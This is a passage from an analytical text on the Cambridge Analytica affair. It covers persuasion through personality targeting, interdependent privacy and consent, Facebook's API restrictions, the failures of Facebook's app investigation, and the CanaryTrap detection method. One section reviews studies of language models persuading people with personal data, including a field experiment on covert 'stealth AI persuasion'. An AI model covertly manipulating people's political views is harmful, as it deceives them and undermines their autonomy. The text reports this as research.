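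Some commentators took the ICO's findings to mean that the affair had been exaggerated. That is fair as a comment on the company's advertising, but its use of ordinary methods is hardly reassuring for privacy. Any competent data scientist with the same access could have built something similar, so Cambridge Analytica's bankruptcy did not by itself end the risk.

### Ads matched to personality

Even accurate scores would be little use for persuasion unless people responded better to ads that suited their personality. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports on three Facebook advertising campaigns, all for consumer products, that reached about 3.7 million people.

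Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used likes as a substitute. They showed ads to people who had liked pages typical of introverts, such as "Stargate," or of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh."

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Each woman saw an ad written for either introverts or extraverts, whether or not it matched her own type. Women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, although they weren't more likely to click. The second campaign, for a crossword app, tested ads matched to openness in the same way, and people who saw a matching ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. The third campaign advertised a puzzle game. The researchers' ad for introverts led to about 1.2 times as many installs per person reached as the company's usual ad.

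The effect is much smaller in absolute terms. In the beauty campaign, about 15 per 100,000 women bought something after seeing a matching ad, compared with about 10 per 100,000 after a mismatched one, or one extra sale for roughly every 19,000 women reached. That can still be worthwhile for a shop that pays very little per ad, and the matching ads earned a better return.

In a 2018 reply, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the campaigns weren't proper randomized experiments. The researchers who ran the campaigns chose the audience for each ad, but Facebook's system selected which people in that audience saw it, favoring those it predicted were likely to respond. People who saw a matching ad could therefore have differed from those who saw a mismatched one in ways unrelated to the match.

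The crossword results give some reason to take this seriously. Among people low in openness, the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched ad 8,926, though random assignment with equal budgets should have given similar numbers. Nearly all of the benefit of matching came from this group. Among people high in openness, the matching ad did slightly worse, a difference small enough to be chance. The puzzle-game campaign has a simpler weakness, since it compared two slogans on only one audience. Matz and colleagues reported further evidence that the winning slogan wasn't just more appealing to everyone, but a comparison with an extraverted audience would have been a clearer test.

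Voters are also harder to persuade than shoppers, because most already have a party and hear from the other side as well. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 randomized experiments on political ads during the 2016 presidential campaign and found small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. If effects barely depend on who receives an ad, there is little to gain from targeting by personality.

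Some evidence does suggest that matching ads to personality makes them more persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used political ads that ran on Facebook in the UK between 2019 and 2021, and a language model rated how well each would appeal to people depending on their openness. In a pilot with 565 participants, a popup warning about targeted ads didn't significantly reduce their persuasiveness, and the matched ads kept an advantage. But finding an ad persuasive in a survey is very different from changing one's vote, so the result casts more doubt on warning labels than it lends support to fears of stolen elections.

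### Cruz, Trump and Brexit

The clearest evidence that the company used its profiles in campaigns is from before the presidential race. In October 2014, a Canadian company called AggregateIQ (AIQ) placed online ads, some of them on Facebook, for SCL's clients in the US midterm elections. The ICO understood that SCL had used its own and GSR's profiling to help aim ads at particular groups of voters, but it couldn't determine from the digital evidence which of GSR's data, if any, went into any specific part of a campaign.

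Ted Cruz's campaign was a Cambridge Analytica client in 2015, when the company had all of Kogan's data. Cruz lost the Republican nomination to Donald Trump. According to the FTC, Nix, SCL and Cambridge Analytica told Kogan that their clients' feedback had been very positive. That suggests the clients liked the product, but a campaign has no easy way to tell whether a voter would have made the same choice without the ad.

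The company then moved to Trump's campaign, which paid it millions of dollars. After the election it tried to take credit for the win, saying its data had helped set the candidate's travel schedule and place online ads viewed 1.5 billion times. The Intercept noted that the company later played down psychological profiling, and that it was unclear whether the campaign had used the Facebook data or any model derived from it. The ICO wrote only that it suspected some use in the 2016 election. It also found evidence that SCL had applied similar personality models to data from the Republican National Committee, so the method may have reached the campaign even if Kogan's data didn't.

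The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2020 that it hadn't been able to obtain Cambridge Analytica's internal communications because the British authorities had seized them. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said that the Senate committee had never asked her office for the material and that she would have shared it in response to a proper request.

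The claim about the Brexit referendum is much weaker. The ICO concluded that GSR's data could not have been used there, because the data Kogan shared with SCL covered registered voters in the United States. Cambridge Analytica seemed to have done limited work for the campaign group Leave.EU, but this involved membership data from the UK Independence Party. There was evidence that SCL and GSR had meant to target British voters in 2014, but they apparently never carried out the plan.

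AIQ also worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the EU. At the 2021 hearing, the MP Kevin Brennan challenged Denham with new evidence from Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, about how closely AIQ had worked with that company. He also cited a finding by Canada's privacy commissioner that AIQ had used SCL's datasets illegally. Denham accepted that Kaiser's evidence might be relevant, but said her office had found no close relationship between AIQ and Cambridge Analytica at the time of the referendum. The dispute matters for judging AIQ, but it doesn't show that Kogan's American data would have been useful to a British campaign.

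### What personal data adds to persuasion by AI

Cambridge Analytica's clients had to write their ads in advance and then choose an audience for each one. A language model can write a different message for each person and change its approach during a conversation. If the cost of writing thousands of ads limited personality targeting, it no longer does.

Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that an AI model with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than human debaters without it. This figure includes any advantage the model would have had over human debaters even without the data, but research in this area often cites it as the effect of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, attributes the figure to Salvi and colleagues and presents it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. Because the figure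 refers to odds, an 81.2% increase would raise a debater's chance of success from 50% to about 64%.

The new experiment in *Successive Training Stages* can't settle the question either. Participants gave their demographic details and political values, and every model used this information in the same way to write about ten political topics. The experiment can therefore compare the models, but it can't measure what the information added.

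*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more direct comparison by estimating how far people's views moved when a model used a particular strategy. On the study's scale, tailored messages were associated with a shift of 0.082 (95% confidence interval 0.041 to 0.124). The estimates were 0.085 for asking people questions in order to personalize the conversation, 0.121 for building rapport, and 0.379 for calls to action. The study analyzed each strategy separately, so some of these estimates may reflect other features of the same conversations. Still, tailoring seems to help a little, though less than some techniques that need no personal data.

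The estimate for asking questions also matters for chatbots. Cambridge Analytica had to get Omar's likes through Ruth because he would never have taken the survey, but a chatbot already talking to him can ask what he cares about.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also found that personalization mattered less than how developers trained and prompted a model. But the evidence is still thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covered AI persuasion in general and found only seven studies that met its criteria.

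Many of these experiments measure people's views immediately before and after they read a message or talk to a model. Campaigns need the change to last until election day, among people who have plenty of other things to read. The most relevant test so far is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Its result suggests that even long, covert exposure to a capable model may barely change most people's political views.

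## Why one person's consent cannot protect their friends

Most of the people in Cambridge Analytica's data lost their privacy through a friend's decision. Researchers call this interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what other people choose to share. Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia coined the term in a 2013 paper about Facebook apps.

Humbert and Huguenin describe two sources of the problem in *Interdependent Privacy (IDP)*. First, the same data often concern several people. A group photo shows everyone in it, and Ruth's contact list contains details that Omar trusted her with. Second, connected people resemble each other, so data about one allow guesses about the rest. Friends tend to have similar ages and tastes. Relatives share DNA, so if Omar's sister uploads her genetic test results to a website, she also reveals a good deal about Omar's DNA.

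The difference affects which remedies work. Facebook could keep Omar's birthday from apps by refusing to send it, but a company could still guess his age from his friends' ages, because the guess requires no data from Omar.

### How 270,000 people exposed tens of millions

A short formula explains most of the scale of the affair. Suppose that a share p of all users install an app, that they decide independently of one another, and that Omar has k friends. Each friend has a 1 − p chance of not installing it, so the chance that none of them installs it is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one does, and that the app can reach Omar's data, is:

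1 − (1 − p)^k

Facebook counted 270,000 installers of Kogan's app, and Symeonidis and colleagues use an average of 200 friends per user. If we assume a round 200 million American Facebook users, the share who installed the app, p, is 0.00135. The chance that at least one of a user's friends installed it is then about 24%, or 47 million people. The FTC alleged 50 to 65 million, so ordinary friend counts are enough to explain a total of that size.

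The chance varies a lot with the number of friends a person has:

| Friends | Chance that at least one used the app |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 500 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 74% |

Real friend counts are uneven, which slightly lowers the number of people exposed. One friend's installation is enough to expose someone, so each extra friend adds less to the risk. If half of all users had 50 friends and the other half had 350, the average would still be 200, but the app would reach 22% of people. The number rises, however, if the people who install the app have more friends than average. With 240 friends each, 270,000 app users would have about 65 million friendships.

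Friendships also cluster, as when Ruth's friends Omar and Jess are friends with each other. *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age* (Radaelli, Sapiezynski et al., 2018) proves that if installations are random, this clustering does not affect the result, and only the number of friends each person has does.

Clustering does matter when an app spreads from friend to friend. If Ruth talks Jess into taking the quiz, the developer gains nothing new about Omar. Symeonidis and colleagues simulated networks of a million users and found that, for this reason, each extra installation in a close-knit group exposed few new people. In networks with a few extremely popular people, spread between friends increased exposure, because those people were more likely to pick up an app from their friends and each then exposed far more people. Kogan's paid survey takers were probably more scattered than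 the players of a popular game, so the simple formula is a reasonable fit.

Private conversations are harder to collect this way than profiles. Ruth can expose Omar's whole profile, but only the conversations he has had with her. If 1% of people let an app read their messages, the app could read about 2% of the conversations on the network by Radaelli and colleagues' formula, because either party can expose a conversation. With 200 friends per person, the same 1% would expose about 87% of profiles.

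That protection is much weaker if the observer can also follow the contacts of contacts. Radaelli and colleagues tested this on a month of mobile-phone records, using the two-step rule in US surveillance policy at the time. An observer with access to 1% of the people could see up to 46% of all communications.

### What apps took from friends

Kogan's app was small by Facebook's standards. TripAdvisor, by comparison, had about 10 million monthly users, and Symeonidis and colleagues estimated that a person with 200 friends had a more than 78% chance of having at least one friend who used it.

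They also found that 1,202 of the 16,808 apps in their dataset, or about 7%, could collect friends' data. Of those, 207 had at least 10,000 monthly users. Most of the 207 requested only one kind of data about friends, but a few requested eleven, and nearly half requested friends' photos.

About a third of the 207 apps requested information about a user's friends that they didn't request about the user. That can be reasonable, as with a birthday calendar, but it means Ruth couldn't judge what an app took from her friends by looking at what it took from her.

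Some developers owned several apps, and one had more than a hundred. Because Facebook gave each app the same user ID for Omar, a developer could combine his likes from Ruth's quiz with his location from a game that Jess played. One developer could have collected 18 kinds of data about an app user's friends this way. These counts are upper limits because the dataset didn't include privacy settings and the researchers assumed that every request succeeded.

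Online file storage has the same problem, since an app that can read all of Ruth's files can also read the ones Omar shared with her. Harkous and Aberer (2017), in *If You Can't Beat them, Join them*, studied 183 Google Drive users. For each user, they added up the fraction of files that each outside company could read. The median was 1.00 for companies the users had let in themselves and 1.39, or 39% higher, for companies their collaborators had let in. Among people who shared at least 60% of their files, the collaborators' figure was 523% higher. The researchers didn't know which apps the collaborators had installed, so they gave each one the apps of a random user from the dataset. The percentages are therefore rough, but it makes sense that the choices of twenty collaborators would expose a person's files more than that person's own choices.

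### Why considerate people install the app anyway

Biczók and Chia also treated the problem as a game in which two users each decide whether to install an app. The person who installs it benefits, and the friend loses privacy. In the simplified version below, which uses invented numbers, each install gives the installer 3 points and takes 5 from the friend. Ruth's score comes first in each cell.

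| | Omar installs | Omar doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth installs** | −2, −2 | 3, −5 |
| **Ruth doesn't** | −5, 3 | 0, 0 |

Ruth gains 3 points by installing the app whether or not Omar does, and the same is true for him. So they both install it and end up with −2 each, when they would each have had 0 if both had refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Asking each of them for consent doesn't help, because each would sincerely say yes.

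Of course, Ruth may care about Omar. Pu and Grossklags (2014), in *An Economic Model and Simulation Results of App Adoption Decisions on Networks*, extended the game to large networks of people who do care about their friends. With slightly different letters, a user's payoff from installing is:

(v + 1)θ − w·e·n/(v + 1) − c

Here v is the number of friends who already use the app, θ is how much the user likes it, and c measures the downsides of installing it, including the user's own loss of privacy. The middle term represents guilt, which depends on the harm e to each friend, the number of friends n, and how much the user cares about them, w.

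Suppose Ruth has 200 friends, θ is 2, e is 0.02, and w and c are both 1. If none of her friends has the app, her payoff is 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so she refuses it. If just one friend has it, her payoff is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so she installs it. The app is more fun when a friend has it too, and she feels half as guilty, although it will collect the same data through her account.

Pu and Grossklags assumed that guilt divides in this way, so their model isn't evidence that it does. Their simulations give another reason why invasive apps can succeed. An app's popularity ranking often failed to reflect the harm it did to friends, and later users mostly choose by ranking, so even well-informed people who care about their friends may install a harmful app.

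People say they care about their friends' privacy but would pay little to protect it. In a survey of 114 people by Symeonidis and colleagues, 69% always wanted to know when their own apps collected friends' data, though the sample was not typical because the researchers recruited from their own social circles. Penn State researchers estimated that Facebook users valued a friend's data at less than one cent when an app needed it, and less than three cents when it didn't.

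Some people also expose their friends' data because they don't know apps can collect it. Stockholm University's *The Cambridge Analytica case highlights the need to consider privacy* cites a 2011 study in which about half of the respondents didn't know how much apps could collect, including basic data about their friends. Reminders seem to help. In a dissertation experiment, Franz made other people's data more noticeable while participants were deciding, and they violated others' privacy significantly less often. Even with a reminder, though, Ruth still makes the decision for her friends.

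### Learning about people who shared nothing

Kogan could score Omar only because he had Omar's likes. Other research suggests that friends' data can be enough on their own.

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) estimated that predictions of a person's Twitter posts based on their contacts' posts could reach about 95% of the accuracy attainable for that person. In *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent*, Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2020) cite this figure as evidence against relying on individual consent.

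The 95% figure is a share of the best possible accuracy. If the best possible method could predict 60% of what Omar writes, his friends' posts would allow about 57%, rather than 95%. The figure is also a theoretical limit on what the data contain, and a real company's model might do much worse. Still, it suggests that Omar would gain little protection by deleting his own posts while his friends kept theirs.

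Users can also expose information about people who never join a service. *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017) used old data from a defunct social network to test whether its users had given away information about non-users. Users' profiles and contact lists helped predict non-users' sexual orientation and relationship status. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contact lists.

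VoxEU's *Can we have too much data* calls it a privacy violation when a company predicts the behavior of people who haven't shared their data. That seems too broad. Medical researchers learn from volunteers that smoking causes cancer, and anyone can then infer that a smoker who took no part in the study is at higher risk. A rule against all such inferences would forbid much useful science. The objection is much stronger when a company infers something sensitive about one person, such as Omar's sexuality, from the particular people he knows.

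Inference can also lower the price people get for their data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2019) models a market in which a platform buys data from users whose information is correlated. Suppose data about either Ruth or Omar reveal 90% of what there is to know about the other, and each would want $10 to give up their privacy entirely. If Ruth sells her data, Omar has only about $1 worth of privacy left to protect, so he'll accept a little over $1. Ruth can expect Omar to sell, so she'll accept the same amount. The platform then buys $20 worth of privacy for about $2.

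These dollar figures are only an illustration, but Acemoglu and colleagues find the same general effect, in which other people's sharing lowers the price of a person's data. When people value privacy highly, selling data can leave society worse off because each seller ignores the harm to others.

The model weakens the common argument that people who give up their privacy for so little money can't care much about it. Omar may care a great deal and still sell his data for $1, because refusing would protect so little of his privacy. Kogan's survey takers received a few dollars, while their friends received nothing.

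### Can Ruth consent for Omar?

The case against relying on app users' consent can be put as a short argument:

1. A person's consent can authorize the use of their own data only.
2. The data in a social graph are also other people's data.
3. Therefore, one user's consent can't authorize an app to collect them.

Premise 2 is hard to deny for Omar's birthday and likes, because they are about him and he entered them himself. But a friendship is about both people, so neither is its sole owner.

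Facebook answered that Omar had already consented through his settings. Lovato and colleagues list four conditions for valid consent: the person understands the agreement, isn't coerced, agrees knowingly and intentionally, and authorizes a specific course of action. A default setting that Omar never changed fails most of these conditions. Symeonidis and colleagues add that he doesn't know which apps his friends have installed, and that many Facebook friends aren't close enough for him to trust their judgment.

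Premise 1 is the weak point, because ordinary life is full of exceptions to it.

If Ruth told a colleague that Omar was moving to Leeds, few people would think she needed to ask him first. If she passed on Omar's medical diagnosis without asking, most people would think she had wronged him. She lacks his permission in both cases, so that can't explain the difference. It depends on whether Omar could reasonably expect her to repeat the information to that person, which is close to Nissenbaum's account of contextual integrity.

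Ruth doesn't need Omar's consent to save his phone number in her address book. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to people who process data for purely personal purposes, and it gives keeping addresses as an example. But Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues argue in *Addressing the Address Books' (Interdependent) Privacy Issues* that this exemption covers only Ruth. If her email provider uses the entries for its own purposes, such as advertising, it has duties to Omar, including showing him the data on request.

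Omar would have trouble enforcing them. Two of the researchers opened accounts with five email providers, saved each other's details, and asked the providers for the data held about them. None of the five handed over the entry in the other researcher's address book. Proton said this would be too technically complex, GMX said it merely provided a product, and Google said it might harm the rights of others. Google had a point, because telling Omar who has saved his number would reveal something about those people. Giving him more control can therefore reduce Ruth's privacy.

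Group photos raise a different difficulty because nobody in the picture can share only their own part. Humbert and Huguenin mention cryptographic tools that would require everyone's consent before anyone could post a group photo. That might work for four people at dinner, but it would almost never work for a whole friend list. If each of 200 friends independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of all of them agreeing would be about 1 in 28,500. For birthdays and likes, which can be shared separately, an app could leave out the friends who refused.

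These cases suggest a more modest first premise, that Ruth's consent can cover only those uses of Omar's data that he could reasonably expect when he shared it with her. Her consent would probably cover a calendar that reminds her of his birthday, but it would not cover a quiz that copies his likes for a political consultancy, however clearly the permission screen described the plan to her. Better wording on that screen could therefore never have been a complete solution.

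The premise leaves room for disagreement about what people can expect. If every popular app collects friends' data, Omar might come to expect it, and a company could then defend the practice as common. Expectations have to be based on what people would accept if they understood the arrangement, because otherwise the premise would justify whatever platforms already do.

### Consent that depends on friends' choices

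Lovato and colleagues propose a different kind of setting, which they call distributed consent. Omar could choose to share his data only with friends whose own settings are strict enough. Their simulations use three levels:

- **Level 0:** The user shares with all friends, and outside apps can collect data through the account.
- **Level 1:** The user shares with all friends, but apps can't collect data through the account.
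- **Level 2:** The same as level 1, except that the user shares only with friends at level 1 or 2.

If Ruth is at level 0 and Jess is at level 1, Omar can choose level 2 and share his likes with Jess but not Ruth. Ruth's quiz can't collect his likes because she can't see them.

The researchers tested this on Facebook friendship networks from 95 American colleges, recorded in September 2005. They put two-thirds of users at level 0 and divided the rest between levels 1 and 2. In the stronger attack, an outsider controlled 1% of the level 0 accounts and could see or infer data about anyone up to two steps away. Under the default settings, the outsider could observe nearly everyone.

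Level 2 made little difference to the number of accounts observed until about one in five users had chosen it, after which the number fell quickly. When a third of users were at level 2, close to half of all accounts went unobserved, including some at lower levels whose friends had stopped passing their data along. Lovato and colleagues compare this to herd immunity. The same adoption rate halved the number of users observed by a weaker attack, which had initially observed about half of them.

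These results are encouraging, but they depend on one-third of users choosing the strictest setting. That is the highest adoption possible in this setup, reached only if every user who cares about privacy chooses that setting. Lovato and colleagues report that this would block only about 22% of the data flowing between friends, averaged over all users. A third of users would each withhold data from the two-thirds of their friends at level 0, and ⅓ × ⅔ is about 22%. For Omar, choosing level 2 would mean hiding his posts from most of his friends, which is a lot to ask of someone who joined Facebook to keep in touch with them.

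The simulation also assigned settings at random, so popular people were no more or less careful than anyone else. Using a second platform made protection much harder, because an outsider could reach Omar through whichever service had the weaker settings. With two platforms, large-scale protection required at least 90% of level 2 users to use the same strict setting on both.

Distributed consent works better against an app like Kogan's, which collected data from no further than its users' friends. Nobody at level 2 would have been exposed to it, even if very few people had chosen that level. But Facebook could have protected every user in the same way if it had stopped sending friends' data to apps, and Omar wouldn't have had to hide anything from Ruth.

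## How platforms restricted access, and what the restrictions cost

Facebook eventually stopped sending friends' data to most apps. The new rules protected data that apps hadn't yet collected but had no effect on the copies developers already had, and Facebook's attempt to trace those copies largely failed. The rules also cut off some people with good reasons to use the data, including academics who studied Facebook.

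### An app could see only friends who also used it

Facebook announced Graph API v2.0 at its developer conference on 30 April 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a company survey the year before had shown that users worried about sharing data with apps and thought apps requested more data than they needed. In the keynote, Facebook promised that "everyone has to choose to share their own data with an app themselves".

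The new version had no permissions for friends' birthdays, likes or photos. It kept the `user_friends` permission but narrowed it considerably. The web developer Freitag explains in *Facebook API Now Requires Review for user_friends Permission* that an app receives only those friends who have also logged in to it and granted the same permission. Under v1.0, Ruth's quiz could request her friend list and get Omar's likes with it, but under v2.0 the same request returns an empty list until one of her friends also logs in to the quiz and grants the permission.

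Under v1.0, a friendship was visible to an app if either friend installed it. If a share p of all users install the app, independently of one another, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)². It drops to p² under v2.0, because both friends must install the app. For an app with 1% of users, the share of visible friendships falls from about 2% to 0.01%. For an app with 30% of users, it falls from 51% to 9%. Friends often use the same apps, so the real shares under v2.0 are probably higher, but everyone on the lists has at least installed the app. Under this rule, Kogan would have collected about 270,000 profiles rather than tens of millions.

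Facebook also began reviewing apps that requested more than basic data, and it let people refuse individual permissions. Ruth could now give the quiz her birthday without sharing her likes. Facebook also gave each app a different ID for the same new user, so two companies could no longer match their records by Facebook ID alone.

Symeonidis and colleagues found that apps could still retrieve some friends' data through API versions up to 2.3. The keynote promise also didn't take effect right away, because existing apps, including Kogan's, kept the old access for another year. Facebook told developers about this, but the Justice Department alleged that it didn't tell users.

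### Some developers kept the old access for longer

After April 2015, Facebook privately let more than two dozen developers, which the Justice Department calls "whitelisted developers", keep collecting friends' data. They included games companies, retailers, technology companies and makers of dating apps. Some had this access for months and others for years.

A few had received it as part of a test, and Facebook left it on until June 2018, two months after Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica. Others had permission to access particular kinds of data about friends, such as likes, locations, religion, relationship status and photos. Omar could not have discovered any of this from his settings.

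While preparing v2.0, Facebook had checked whether the apps that would lose data bought advertising, earned it money or offered it data in return. The government's complaint doesn't establish that Facebook picked the whitelisted developers on that basis, and leaving a test running could be carelessness. But the checks suggest that the company considered more than privacy when deciding who would lose access.

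Phone makers had a separate arrangement. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) cited New York Times reporting that Huawei, OPPO, TCL and other device makers had access to users' profile data, photos, contact information and private messages, under agreements going back to at least 2010. A manufacturer that builds Facebook into its phones needs much of this data to show people their own accounts. But someone who limited a post to friends would hardly have expected a friend's phone maker to have access to it.

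### The restrictions of March and April 2018

Within days of the first press reports, Facebook's *Cracking Down on Platform Abuse* (2018) set out six measures:

- Facebook would investigate every app that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 changes.
- It would tell people when an app had misused their data.
- It would cut off an app's access to anyone who hadn't used the app for three months.
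- Without a review, apps could request only a person's name, profile photo and email address.
- The page where people manage their apps would become easier to find.
- Facebook would pay people who reported developers for misusing data.

Facebook acknowledged that it had planned some of this already, and that some of it related to new EU data-protection law.

On 26 March, *Facebook Platform Changes in Development* (Archibong, 2018) announced that Facebook had paused all app reviews and that the `user_friends` permission now required review. Until then, any app could request the permission without review. Freitag compared archived copies of Facebook's documentation and dated the change to between 21 and 28 March. The requirement seemed at first to apply only to new apps. Existing apps soon had to comply too, judging by a notice that the developer OMTesla copied into a support forum (*Facebook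 APP review question*), which set a deadline of 1 August 2018 for submitting an app for review.

Nine more changes followed on 4 April. Schroepfer (2018), in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, described them as the most important ones:

| Area | What changed |
|---|---|
| Events | Apps lost access to guest lists and to posts on an event's page. Facebook planned to admit only approved apps in future. |
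| Groups | Apps needed approval from Facebook and a group administrator. They lost the member list, and could see who had written a post only if that member allowed it. |
| Pages | Apps needed Facebook's approval for any future access to posts and comments on pages. |
| Facebook Login | Apps needed approval for likes, photos, posts, videos, check-ins, events and groups. They could no longer request religious or political views, relationship details, education, work history, custom friend lists, or records of what people read, watched, heard and played. |
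| Instagram | Facebook shut down an older Instagram API immediately. |
| Search and account recovery | People could no longer find someone by typing in a phone number or email address. |
| Call and text history | Facebook would delete logs older than a year and upload less data from Android phones. |
| Data providers | Facebook would close Partner Categories, which let outside data companies offer ad targeting on Facebook. |
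| App controls | From 9 April, a link above the News Feed led people to a list of their apps. Facebook also told them whether Cambridge Analytica might have received their data. |

The changes to events and groups matter most for interdependent privacy. Four years after v2.0, Ruth could still let an app read her events, which would reveal that Omar was coming to her party. A group member could also let an app read a closed group's posts. Facebook had removed the permissions with "friends" in their names but left others that exposed friends in the same way.

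The search change addressed a different problem, which was that anyone with a list of phone numbers could enter them one by one and collect the public profiles that came up. Facebook believed most of its users' profiles could have been copied this way. But the feature also had legitimate uses, especially where many people share a name or where typing one takes a lot of effort. In Bangladesh, it accounted for 7% of all searches.

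Zuckerberg admitted that some of the uses Facebook was closing off were legitimate. In remarks collected in AdExchanger's *Zuck Speaks*, he said it was "not unreasonable" for people to take part in a group through an outside app. Facebook stopped allowing this anyway because too many apps would have had access to other people's content.

### The current rule for friend lists

The `user_friends` permission still exists in 2026. According to Facebook's login documentation, two friends appear on each other's friend lists in an app only if both have installed it and granted the permission. If Ruth is the first to log in to a game, her list is empty. When her friend Omar later joins and grants the permission, his list includes Ruth, and the game can add him to hers the next time it requests her list.

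A developer must pass a review to use the permission, which generally takes up to three business days, according to Facebook's documentation. Asking for data the app doesn't need is a common reason for rejection. Under Meta's permissions reference, developers need the same review for everything except the email address and public profile, unless they own or manage the data. Meta also verifies the businesses behind apps that want advanced access, and it may require developers to complete a yearly check on how they use data. Users can refuse any permission, and a permission lapses if an app doesn't use it for 90 days.

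Under v1.0, developers had to follow a similar rule about necessary data, but Facebook rarely checked in advance whether they did. Facebook now does its review before a developer receives any data. A developer can still describe a harmless use and later do something else. The limit to mutual users protects better against this because it works even if the developer lies.

### What happened to the investigation Zuckerberg promised

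None of these rules affected the copies of data that developers already had. Digiday's *'The data hasn't gone away'* pointed out that someone with an old list of names, birthdays and genders could still use it to target those people with Facebook ads. It suggested that Facebook could give users new IDs so the old ones no longer led to their profiles. That would have helped a little, though a name and a birthday are often enough to find someone again.

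Zuckerberg responded on 21 March 2018 with the App Developer Investigation. Facebook would examine every app that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 changes, audit the suspicious ones, and ban any that refused or failed an audit. *An Update on Our App Investigation and Audit* (Archibong, 2018) describes two phases. Staff would first identify all these apps, then, where they had concerns, interview developers, send them detailed questions and sometimes inspect their premises. By May 2018 they had investigated thousands of apps and suspended about 200.

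In the next major update, 16 months later, Archibong (2019) reported in *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* that Facebook had "addressed" millions of apps and suspended tens of thousands, which came from about 400 developers. Swift (2019), in *Facebook bans tens of thousands of apps following Cambridge Analytica files*, put the number of suspended apps at more than 20,000, an average of more than 50 per developer.

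These numbers are a poor measure of misuse. Many of the apps were unreleased tests, and Facebook suspended many others because their developers hadn't answered its questions. It banned only a few outright, including myPersonality, which had supplied the data for Kosinski and colleagues' research on likes. Archibong wrote that the app had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place" and that it had refused an audit. Facebook also sued Rankwave, a South Korean analytics company, for failing to cooperate.

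In the same update, Facebook said it hadn't confirmed any misuse beyond the cases it had already made public. This offers little reassurance, because Facebook's records had gaps, and a developer who had quietly sold the data in 2013 could expect to escape notice by giving plausible answers.

An internal Facebook presentation from September 2018 gives a better idea of how much there was to investigate. A court unsealed it in early 2023 during the users' lawsuit, after Meta, according to Kint, fought to keep it secret. A CNN report carried by WRAL TechWire says the slides counted nearly 87,000 developers in China, 42,000 in Russia, and a handful in Cuba, Iran and North Korea who may have had access to user data under the old rules. In their letter, the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders cited nearly 90,000 in China, more than 42,000 in Russia, and thousands in other countries that Facebook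 considered high-risk, including Iran and North Korea.

The senators worried that foreign intelligence services could have used the data, and they found the Chinese figure remarkable because Facebook has never had permission to operate in China. Their concern is reasonable, but access isn't evidence of spying. A developer in China might have been making games for customers abroad, and the slides didn't show what data each developer could get. The more telling comparison is with the roughly 400 developers whose apps Facebook had suspended worldwide a year later.

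Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the documents "an artifact from a different product at a different time". The slides had projected that the investigation would continue until at least 2020. In 2023 Meta wouldn't tell CNN whether the investigation was still going on or how many apps it had covered since.

In September 2026, a technology expert testified in New Mexico's lawsuit that developers had "rampantly" farmed user data and that Facebook had closed investigations of dubious developers without taking action, according to Law360's *Facebook Third-Party Apps Took User Data, Jury Told*. A former Facebook employee then told the jury that executives' anger over the cost and pressure to finish had weakened the company's post-Cambridge Analytica investigation, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. The jury found that Meta had willfully lied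 26 times, and Law360 lists the investigation among the subjects of those lies.

Judge Francis Mathew went further in October, when he set Meta's $25 billion penalty and concluded that the investigation was "willfully ineffective" (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). He attributed this to weak enforcement, poor investigative techniques, pressure from senior leaders to keep costs down, and a concern to avoid setting a precedent for future investigations. He also found that when Facebook promised a thorough investigation, it knew it couldn't carry one out or make developers delete the data, because its records were too poor and it hadn't vetted the developers.

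Meta plans to appeal. If the finding stands, Facebook's statement that it had confirmed no further misuse deserves very little weight. The ruling does not establish how many other developers passed on data as Kogan did, and the records are so poor that probably nobody can work that out now.

### Catching misuse with planted accounts

An investigator without good records can look for signs of misuse instead. In 2020 Shehroze Farooqi and colleagues published a method for this called CanaryTrap. They created Facebook accounts with email addresses used nowhere else, installed apps with those accounts, and watched who emailed the addresses. If an address shared only with a horoscope app starts receiving offers from a loan company, it has probably leaked through the app.

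Giving each app its own address is simplest, but a grid needs far fewer addresses. Suppose an investigator arranges 1,024 apps in 32 rows and 32 columns and assigns one address to each row and each column. Each app then receives two addresses, and 64 addresses cover all the apps. If unexpected mail arrives at the addresses for row 5 and column 9, the app where they cross is the likely source. When several apps leak at once, the investigator has to test the apps at the possible crossings separately.

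Farooqi and colleagues monitored 1,024 Facebook apps and linked unexpected email to 16 of them. Some of the messages were spam or attempts at extortion. Outsiders can use this method to check a company's claims because it doesn't require the platform's help.

It would probably have missed Kogan's app, however, because an invented person has no voter record for Cambridge Analytica to match. Planted accounts can reveal misuse only when someone uses the data to contact them or leaves some other visible trace.

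### Google and Apple

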